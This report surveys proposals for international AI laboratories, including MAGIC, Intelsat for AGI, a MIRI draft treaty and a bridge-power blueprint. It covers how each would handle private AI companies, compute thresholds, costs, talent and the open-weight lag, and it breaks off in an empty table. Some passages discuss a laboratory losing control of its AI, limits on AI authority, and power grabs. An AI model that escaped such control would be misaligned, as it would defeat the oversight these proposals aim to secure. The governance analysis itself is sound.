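# The role of private AI companies in proposed international AI laboratories

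## What is an international AI laboratory, and what would it need from private companies?

An international AI laboratory is a body that several governments would set up and oversee to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and think tanks have proposed many versions since 2023, usually under names such as "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do.) Some authors want to end what they see as a dangerous race between companies. Others want countries outside the United States and China to have advanced AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. Most authors also hope to spread the gains more widely than a private owner would.

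No laboratory of this kind is running yet. The closest is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that European countries have agreed to set up. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will start with a little over €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

### How a laboratory differs from a regulator

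An international AI laboratory trains AI models itself, whereas a regulator writes rules for other people's models and an inspectorate checks whether developers follow them. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought defines its version as a project to develop AGI "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries".

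The most prominent recent diplomacy concerns oversight. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. Three weeks later Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, reported that the coalition had more than 30 countries. The signatories also want to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross a capability threshold, but their proposals don't include building a model.

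Even a much stricter inspectorate would not be a laboratory. *Article IV*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, would have an international agency oversee every training run (the computation that produces a model) of 10²² FLOP or more. FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and this threshold is very low by current standards. One agreement can also create both kinds of body. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, alongside a laboratory with the only facility allowed to train the riskiest systems the agreement permits.

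An inspectorate would need to examine companies' models, while a laboratory would need the resources companies use to build them. Even inspection raises a problem. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them.

How much an international AI laboratory would need from private companies depends on its purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train frontier models, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control them. The safety laboratory might never build a leading model, but its researchers would still need one to study.

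### What building a frontier model takes

To train an AI model, a developer first gathers a huge body of text, code and other material. It then uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts that material well. Next, the developer trains the model on examples and tasks that experts have written or graded, so that it becomes useful and behaves as intended. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

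Staying at the frontier takes more than one such run. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that each generation takes several runs, many experiments and a good number of failures. A laboratory would therefore need a continuous supply of every input below.

**Compute**, meaning chips and data centres, is the easiest requirement to measure. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 10²¹ FLOP and for GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield concludes that rising costs have shut out universities, start-ups, open-source groups and almost all companies, leaving only Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the AI developers partnered with them, and their Chinese equivalents. The field narrows further because roughly three-quarters of the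 world's AI compute is under American control, according to an estimate that Abecassis and colleagues use.

An international laboratory would need **money** to buy compute, and the cluster of chips typically costs about ten times as much as the training run it hosts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) lists the largest commitments. The Stargate consortium of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced $500 billion over four years, and Elon Musk's companies announced an initial $55 billion for a chip-making venture called Terafab. Some of this money may never arrive, but Stargate's figure is several hundred times the European Future AI Lab's opening budget.

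**Training methods** are harder to buy, because frontier companies seldom patent them and instead protect them as trade secrets. A patent is public and a government can license it, but trade secrets are held in private code and employees' memories. No single company has all of these secrets. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that one company's published advances fairly often surprise its rivals, which suggests that their knowledge only partly overlaps.

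**Skilled staff** bring knowledge of those methods with them. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If they are right, even a well-funded laboratory would struggle without skilled staff.

**Data** is less of an obstacle because most of it is on the public internet. Expert-labelled data is scarce, and companies usually commission and own it.

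The remaining input is the **weights** of existing models. Some developers publish theirs, but these open models trail the best closed ones by some months and may carry restrictive licences. Meta's Llama licence, for example, rules out most military uses. A laboratory that obtained a company's best weights would save itself a training run, but it would not learn from them how to produce the next model.

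Governments can offer the companies something in return. Forethought notes that they could promise to buy very large numbers of chips years ahead, commission power plants and remove zoning obstacles to data centres, easing constraints that currently hold the companies back. Governments also make the law, but the companies are well ahead of them on the inputs themselves.

### Why CERN is an imperfect model

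European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of research that no one country could afford. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, member states pay for it from public funds and govern it through a council on which each has two delegates and one vote. Companies have no vote. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over the course of a decade.

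Like an international AI laboratory, CERN depends on expensive shared equipment. But no company was selling what CERN would produce when it was founded in 1954, so its founders did not have to buy out owners, compensate investors or recruit physicists who held stock options. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite CERN's exclusive hold on its collider as a precedent for giving one institution sole charge of advanced AI. The precedent seems weak in this respect. CERN has the only such collider because nobody else has paid for another, whereas the consortium would have to stop businesses that already exist.

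Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that Intelsat is a closer match because people will probably use AGI more for commerce than for war or science. CERN's recent history also supports this comparison, since CERN has partnered with Mistral, a private French developer, to "accelerate AI for science".

A laboratory confined to safety research would also depend on private companies. Chatham House argues that it would be unlikely to control the most capable AI systems, so it would rely on the companies for information about those systems unless the law required companies to share it.

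### Five arrangements

Proposals deal with the companies in five ways.

*Exclusion* gives frontier companies no part in the laboratory. Some proposals add a ban, as in the MAGIC plan, which Miotti and Wasil (2023) restate in *Taking control* and under which only the laboratory could train models above a compute threshold. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. Their plan would not forbid anyone else's work, so companies could still compete.

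Under *absorption*, the companies' staff, chips, models or whole businesses move into the laboratory. Brundage imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that would first pool security and safety work, and later computing power and algorithmic secrets.

Under *contracting*, the laboratory pays companies to build models that the laboratory owns, as Intelsat for AGI would. *Model supply* requires less of companies, which give the laboratory access to models they have built and still own. The AI Safety Project in Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would get its models this way, by agreement with leading developers.

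Under *co-investment*, companies put money or assets into the laboratory and take a share of the returns. Belfield's allied public-private partnership fits this model, at least loosely, since it would pool funds for shared infrastructure. So does the European laboratory proposed in the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. The sequel, *Building CERN for AI*, recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that other programmes have used to combine public and industry money.

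The arrangements differ on four points. The entries below give the usual case, and individual plans depart from it.

| Arrangement | Who owns the resulting model | Who employs the staff | Do companies have votes? | May companies train frontier models outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Laboratory | Laboratory | No | No under a ban, otherwise yes |
| Absorption | Laboratory, with commercial rights open to negotiation | Laboratory, in a full merger | Possibly | Less and less, or not at all |
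| Contracting | Laboratory | Companies | No | Only with approval, in the fullest plan |
| Model supply | Companies | Each side employs its own | No | Yes |
| Co-investment | Laboratory or joint venture | Laboratory or joint venture | Depends on the deal | Usually yes |

Companies could own part of an international laboratory without controlling it. Under Intelsat for AGI, for instance, they could buy equity and collect profits but would get no votes, so the plan combines contracting with co-investment. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative also mixes arrangements, since it might fund new development by companies or contract for access to what they already have. The next table classifies each proposal by its main feature.

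| Proposal | Year | Authors | Arrangement | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues; also Miotti and Wasil | Exclusion, with a ban | Run the world's only advanced AI project |
| Joint laboratory under a safety protocol | 2024 | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Exclusion above a risk threshold | Build systems too risky for licensed companies |
| Bridge-power partnership | 2025 | Abecassis and colleagues | Exclusion, without a ban | Pool mid-sized countries' compute, talent and data |
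| "CERN for AI" | 2024 | Brundage | Absorption | Merge frontier efforts into one secure civilian project |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Contracting, with some model supply | Acquire or develop AI and spread access to it |
| Intelsat for AGI | 2026 | Forethought | Contracting, with co-investment | Hire companies to build AGI for a US-led coalition |
| AI Safety Project | 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Model supply | Do safety research on companies' models |
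| "CERN for AI" (European) | 2024–25 | International Center for Future Generations | Co-investment | Pursue trustworthy AI under member countries' final control |
| Allied public-private partnership | 2025 | Belfield | Co-investment | Share the cost of frontier training infrastructure |
| European Future AI Lab | Due to open 2027 | European governments, as reported by Telecompaper | Co-investment | Reduce reliance on US and Chinese providers |

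Very little of this has been drafted as treaty language. Intelsat for AGI has a draft treaty in plain English, but Forethought published it as work in progress, and its author does not currently plan to continue that line of research. Cass-Beggs and colleagues outline a convention and a protocol, with objectives, possible obligations and a list of institutions, but do not draft the articles. The other research proposals are sketches. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside the politics of a moratorium and the legal rules for enforcing one. Brundage's proposal runs to some 10,000 words but leaves the commercial terms for the reader to work out.

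Drafters have gone further with agreements to restrict AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for an agreement to postpone, potentially for decades, AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Another draft, *International treaty for global compute caps*, omits the proposed laboratory MAGIC, which the accompanying policy paper had exempted from the cap. One commenter welcomed the omission, arguing that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference whether OpenAI or an international organisation builds it. That argument would rule out any laboratory that builds AGI, whatever its terms with private companies.

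For those who want an international laboratory, an arrangement with private companies can go wrong in four ways. The laboratory may lack the *capability* to reach the frontier, or may reach it and then fall behind. Companies may *capture* the laboratory, using its dependence on their staff or computers to influence its decisions in their own interests. *Commercial incentives* may lead it to favour work that sells at the expense of safety or wide access. Companies may also decline to *cooperate*, by withholding what the laboratory needs or by lobbying governments not to create it. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A laboratory that takes more from the companies will probably be more capable, but the companies will also have more ways to influence it.

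## What would happen to companies if the laboratory alone could build frontier AI?

Frontier companies would lose the right to train their next leading models. They would probably keep their data centres and narrower products, and at least one draft would let them continue running their existing models. The best-known plan for such a monopoly is MAGIC.

### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues think auditing a finished model comes too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities while it is still in training. They suggest making training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal for everyone except MAGIC. A footnote describes a version with two thresholds. Runs above the lower one would need close national oversight and regular audits, and only runs above the higher one would be illegal by default.

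Enforcement would start with cloud providers, which supply computing power to almost all AI companies. Member governments would order the providers to block any training run above the limit, and would then check each other's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. But Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon sell cloud computing and also build frontier models or back companies that do, so they would be the first to enforce the ban against themselves and their partners.

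To make the ban last, governments would also keep a directory of AI chips. They would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. Chip designers and manufacturers would therefore lose customers, even though they train no frontier models.

MAGIC would recruit individual experts, not companies or whole teams. It would attract them with funding, prestige and computing power that nobody else could offer, and screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Staff would work in separate compartments under "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. Non-compete clauses would also bar them from similar AI projects after they left. These clauses might add little within member countries, where the ban would have closed most such projects, but they would matter more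 for someone who wanted to take MAGIC's methods abroad.

Companies could still sell narrow AI, meaning systems built for one field, such as medical imaging or fraud detection. Hausenloy and colleagues say most current AI development could therefore continue. That may be true of the number of projects, but frontier companies mainly sell general-purpose models. They might also have to compete with MAGIC in narrow AI, since it would begin with scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and share the results among its members.

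The paper sets politics aside and offers companies no compensation or transition period. It also doesn't explain how MAGIC would obtain the "GPT-4 level" models on which its researchers would first experiment. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would pass national moratoria first and build a treaty on them later. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with safer ones. Chemical manufacturers could sell the replacements, but under MAGIC the laboratory would own the replacement for today's frontier models.

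### Other versions of the ban

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had suggested something similar six months earlier in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build superintelligent AI. All other attempts would be illegal, and no one could sell such a system "off-island" until it was provably safe.

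Hogarth's island could let companies return to the market as sellers, although he does not say who would hold the rights. He also wanted the companies to coordinate more closely or even merge, and said he would support a plan to turn them into an organisation like CERN. These ideas come closer to absorbing the companies than to excluding them. Hogarth was a small shareholder in Anthropic, so he had a personal interest in the outcome.

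A Narrow Path (2024), by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, while companies could train other models above a certain size under licence. National regulators could revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. A later phase would create GUARD, an international body that would develop advanced AI without competitors. Companies would be dissolved as a penalty, not to supply GUARD with staff or chips.

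*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further. It would set up a council, initially of the United States and China, and a technical body to monitor chips, training and research, but no joint laboratory. A "globally-monitored AI development project" appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later. MIRI rejected a joint project as an alternative because nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

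Although it has no laboratory, the MIRI draft is much more specific than the MAGIC paper about what companies could still do:

- **New models.** Companies could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see their code and data. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
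- **Existing models.** Companies could go on running them, including current versions of ChatGPT, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- **Data centres.** Owners could keep them, under monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to house it in a declared facility.
- **Research.** Governments would ban or monitor work on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. This would reach chip companies as well as AI developers.

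### Whom a compute limit would catch

MAGIC and the MIRI draft both set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision often used for training, but in practice it completes perhaps 400 trillion useful ones. At that rate, a thousand chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. The rough costs below use the MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

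| Size of training run | H100 chips | Time needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 16 | 18 days | $500,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | $31 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 290 days | $3.1 billion |

A limit of 10²⁴ would affect far more than a few large companies. The MIRI draft reports that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. To estimate the number of frontier researchers, the draft lists eight developers, namely OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. All eight have almost certainly exceeded the limit, and others have too.

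The number of companies above 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in Forethought's Intelsat-style plan, is much less certain because developers publish little about their largest runs. The MIRI draft cites research by Sevilla and Roldán, who found that the compute used for frontier training grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, the largest runs would have grown fiftyfold from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to 10²⁷ by late 2025 or early 2026, so a handful of companies have probably crossed the threshold by now.

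A fixed limit also becomes looser every year as developers find more efficient training methods. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held since the MAGIC paper appeared in October 2023, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve roughly what required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then, more than was used to train GPT-4. Companies under a ban would have a strong reason to find more efficient methods faster, since efficiency would be the only lawful way left to improve their general-purpose models.

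Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit over time. Three more years of progress at the same rate would bring it down to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in a little over two months. The ban would then cover small start-ups and university departments. MIRI would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would spare small developers some of these reductions but let government inspectors decide what they may study. Under either approach, a rule that first applied to frontier companies would come to cover much of the industry.

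### The case for shutting companies out

Supporters of exclusion argue that competition makes companies careless. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to perform less well, so a company that adopted them would fall behind one that did not. A sole developer would have no such rival, so it could stop when a result worried its researchers and resume when they understood the problem.

By Hogarth's count, about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment in 2021, trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic had 42% of its team on the problem, yet he thought it was "locked in the same race". These figures are old, and they don't prove that money caused the imbalance. A public body might neglect safety for other reasons, such as national prestige. Anthropic's case supports the argument better, because it suggests good intentions don't take a company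 out of the competition.

Hogarth cites CERN as proof that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. MAGIC would remove that motive from companies but might give governments a similar one. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's later systems to automate a large share of economic work, with member states dividing the gains. Governments counting on that money might also object to a long pause.

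How far a ban on companies building frontier AI would end the race depends on where the ban applies. The MIRI draft estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt their protocol first and eventually extend it to everyone. In the meantime, companies in those countries would lose business to companies elsewhere.

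### What the laboratory and the economy would lose

Excluding companies could waste much of what they know, but the laboratory could hire their staff and might not need many of them. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

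Recruits would not bring their employers' private code with them, however, and MAGIC has no plan for obtaining it. Hausenloy and colleagues could answer that MAGIC need not hurry, since its purpose is to build AI as safely as possible. This answer works only if the ban holds. If a developer outside the agreement kept building frontier AI, the time MAGIC spent rediscovering trade secrets would become a serious weakness.

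Safety research might suffer as well. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on it than one central institution. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated sites, each with its own scientific direction. They do not discuss what would happen to the thousands of company researchers MAGIC would not hire. The MIRI draft does cite a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

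Companies would lose much more money now than when Hogarth's proposal and the MAGIC paper appeared. Hogarth counted at least eight organisations that had raised $20 billion between them by 2023. The Stargate consortium has since announced $500 billion for data centres. The MIRI draft acknowledges "costs on industry and financial markets" without estimating them, and mentions compensation only for chips that the US government might seize.

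Companies could not store their equipment until the ban ended, because AI chips usually last only a few years and the proposed delays are much longer. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. MIRI's halt could last for decades. If companies could keep running existing models, as MIRI would permit, their data centres would still earn money. But investors would lose most of what they had paid for future models, and the companies would have a strong reason to fight the ban.

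MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these costs. For anyone who accepts a figure near that, the losses to shareholders hardly matter. Someone who thinks the risk is thousands of times smaller, or that companies can manage it under supervision, will want a remedy that costs companies less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting companies continue training above a compute threshold if they pass audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause any project whose risks were unacceptable. This would preserve far more of the companies' value, but they would still race each other between audits.

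### Would a monopoly be safer?

If a laboratory with no competitors succeeded, whoever ran it might control the most capable AI in the world, and no other developer could build a system to match it. MAGIC's governance only partly addresses this concentration of power. Any country could join the moratorium, but Hausenloy and colleagues suggest "narrow participation in the most advanced research", so most members would depend on a few others to tell them what the laboratory was doing.

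The MIRI draft responds to a related objection, that its controls would help authoritarian governments. It argues that if nothing changes, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. This is a good reason to distrust the present course, but it supports a halt more clearly than it supports a monopoly laboratory, which would also need someone in charge.

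Better internal rules might reduce the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends planning for power grabs by insiders as well as theft. It also recommends that a board set firm limits on the authority of AI systems, and that oversight increase as those systems speed up the project's research. Such rules could stop a rogue director or research team, but they would do little against a board that wanted the power for itself or a member government that controlled the board.

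The laboratory could also lose control of its AI by accident, just as a company could. To guard against this, MAGIC would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would build nothing more capable until it had succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs this would require. If researchers never managed to prove such models safe, MAGIC could not build a more powerful general-purpose model without breaking its commitment. Companies would then be in much the same position as under the MIRI draft, with frontier development closed to everyone.

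## Could a laboratory reach the frontier without the leading companies?

Governments could instead build a public rival to the companies without restricting what the companies train. Such a laboratory could probably produce a strong model within a few years. It seems unlikely to match the best companies year after year on the budgets that governments have announced, and funding may not be the hardest problem.

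Abecassis and colleagues make the fullest case for trying to reach the frontier without the leading companies. Their blueprint for a bridge-power partnership, published in November 2025, has 29 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

### The blueprint's argument

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways in which a mid-sized country could get frontier AI.

| Option | Distance from the frontier | Control over access | Cost |
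|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can restrict or end it | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial, and may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Join a multinational partnership | Frontier "achievable" | Members share it | Shared |

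They adapted the first three rows from *An Airbus for AI*, an earlier paper by the Public AI Network, and added the fourth themselves. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the record of three existing options against hopes for a new one.

The economic argument for pooling is sound, though. Running a model costs more as the number of users grows, so each country can pay for its own use, but training it costs the same however many countries use it. A partnership pays this fixed cost once, rather than once for each national champion its members would otherwise back.

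Abecassis and colleagues don't expect bridge powers to match American or Chinese investment in the short term. They propose concentrating on general abilities such as reasoning and planning, and leaving applications to companies in the member countries. They also see unmet demand for reliable AI in industries that need close control over their tools, and think bridge powers could win customers there through strong data protection and the rule of law.

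They think the compute that bridge powers already have, plan to build or could soon acquire is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more investment. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

### Compute

The blueprint puts America's share of the world's AI compute at three-quarters, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Abecassis and colleagues also give totals in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about a fourteenth of the American total.

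In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of America's working AI compute, and they expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. Both contributed to the blueprint and favour a partnership, so they have no reason to exaggerate the problem.

These shares overstate the difficulty. Several companies divide America's compute and use much of it to serve customers, whereas a laboratory would only have to match the compute that one leading company uses for development. The EU plans five "Gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If those chips were H100s working at the rate assumed earlier, the five sites together could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. Probably only a few companies have reached that scale so far.

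However, the companies will have more computing power by the time the Gigafactories open. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings on AI trends, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If American capacity kept that pace for two years from October 2025, it would reach about 7.3 million H100 equivalents. Half a million H100s would be 7% of that. Newer chips would raise the share, to about a fifth if each did the work of three H100s, but the laboratory would need all five sites to itself.

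Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies. Excluding frontier companies from the laboratory would not reduce its dependence on chipmakers or on the US government, which decides where they may sell. Renting compute from foreign cloud providers would let work start sooner, but the blueprint warns that a provider could cut off service or tamper with the models.

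### Money

Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs for the largest single training run and the largest single cluster of chips.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The first row starts from an estimate that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding salaries. Abecassis and colleagues multiply this by 2.4 each year, the average growth from 2016 to 2024. The second row starts from the cluster that trained Grok 3 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. Neither row is an annual budget, because a frontier company may run several such projects in a year.

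Other forecasts are much higher. According to the blueprint's notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

Recent spending suggests that the blueprint's growth rate is too low. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If the cost of the leading training run grew that fast from 2025, it would reach about $31 billion in 2028. This is a rough upper estimate, since Anthropic's spending also covers experiments and serving customers, but it shows that the projected cost depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

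The European Future AI Lab's opening budget of a little over €1 billion would pay for about one leading training run at the blueprint's 2026 price, leaving almost nothing for staff, failed experiments or the next run. The International Center for Future Generations has proposed €30 to €35 billion for its European laboratory, enough to buy the blueprint's 2028 cluster and operate it for some time. If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, the same money would buy only a fraction of the leading cluster.

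For comparison, the blueprint cites expectations that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, with nearly $100 billion more in China. Governments could raise similar sums if they treated AI as they treat defence, but none of the bridge powers has raised that much yet.

### Training across borders

Even with enough chips, the partnership might not be able to power them all at one site. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that no single European site can supply electricity on the scale that frontier training needs, or is on track to do so soon. The partnership would have to spread the chips across several countries and use them together to train one model.

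Ordinary training is difficult to spread across distant sites because the chips share their results after every small step, and a slow connection would leave most of them waiting. Distributed training reduces the data sent between sites. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then merge what the copies have learned.

One of the two co-wrote a report on these methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation. It concludes that the methods have matured rapidly since 2023 and allow data centres in different countries to work on the same training run. That would let members pool electricity as well as chips, and a country could contribute without sending its hardware abroad. Sweden, for example, could offer plenty of low-carbon power.

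Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest and most attractive distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep a marginal performance advantage, so they propose a few core facilities. A laboratory that relied on distributed training would take a technical risk that a company with one very large site could avoid. Distributed training also only combines existing chips, so it can't close a tenfold gap in the number of chips.

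### Talent

In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues are most optimistic about research talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. From this they infer that bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, perhaps most.

The figure comes from Google Scholar's list of the most-cited researchers under the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. A researcher counts if they now work outside the two countries or originally came from outside them. Someone who left France at 20 and has spent 15 years at an American company therefore counts, as would an American working in London. Researchers from or working in Russia and Iran also count, although neither country is likely to join the partnership.

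The figure shows that the American AI industry depends heavily on immigrants, which gives other countries an opportunity. It does not show how many of the 87 already work in a bridge-power country or how many would move to one. Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, because they measure the influence of published papers, many of them years old, while companies keep their current training methods secret.

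The laboratory might need fairly few people. The low estimates from MIRI and David Luan, in the hundreds or fewer, suggest that a determined recruiter could assemble a team. Abecassis and colleagues propose high salaries, frontier-scale equipment and a public purpose, which would appeal to some researchers at a time when many are uneasy about how companies develop AI. But recruitment would be hard to start, because good researchers want to see the equipment before they join and governments want to see the researchers before they pay for it.

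### Know-how

A team also needs time to learn what works. Meta, whose struggles the blueprint cites, may have recovered somewhat since 2025. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists Meta's new Muse Wonder beside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that a Chinese rival overtook on one index in October 2026. If Meta has recovered, its case suggests that money can eventually bring a developer close to the frontier, but that this takes longer than a government might expect.

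OpenAI's experience is perhaps more worrying for a newcomer. In November 2026 it released figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the online commenter gw attributes the plateau to two years of failed attempts by OpenAI to scale up pretraining. If gw is right, one of the world's most experienced developers lost two years to a problem that its money and staff could not quickly solve.

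Companies guard the knowledge they use to solve such problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a group that would include a public laboratory.

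The leading companies do share some data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining figures despite concern that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), released that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that developers rarely share such data. But the curves only show how good each model was, so a laboratory could use them to see how far behind it was but not to learn how to catch up.

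The best evidence that outsiders can compete on a smaller budget comes from two companies that Abecassis and colleagues cite, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Both came close to frontier performance by using new designs and a narrow focus. However, both are private companies, and each had its own team and methods before any government considered combining them.

### What the open-weight lag measures

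The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. This might suggest that a laboratory could get within a few months of the frontier too.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and the top closed model by then scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

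Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag of four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models.

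| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
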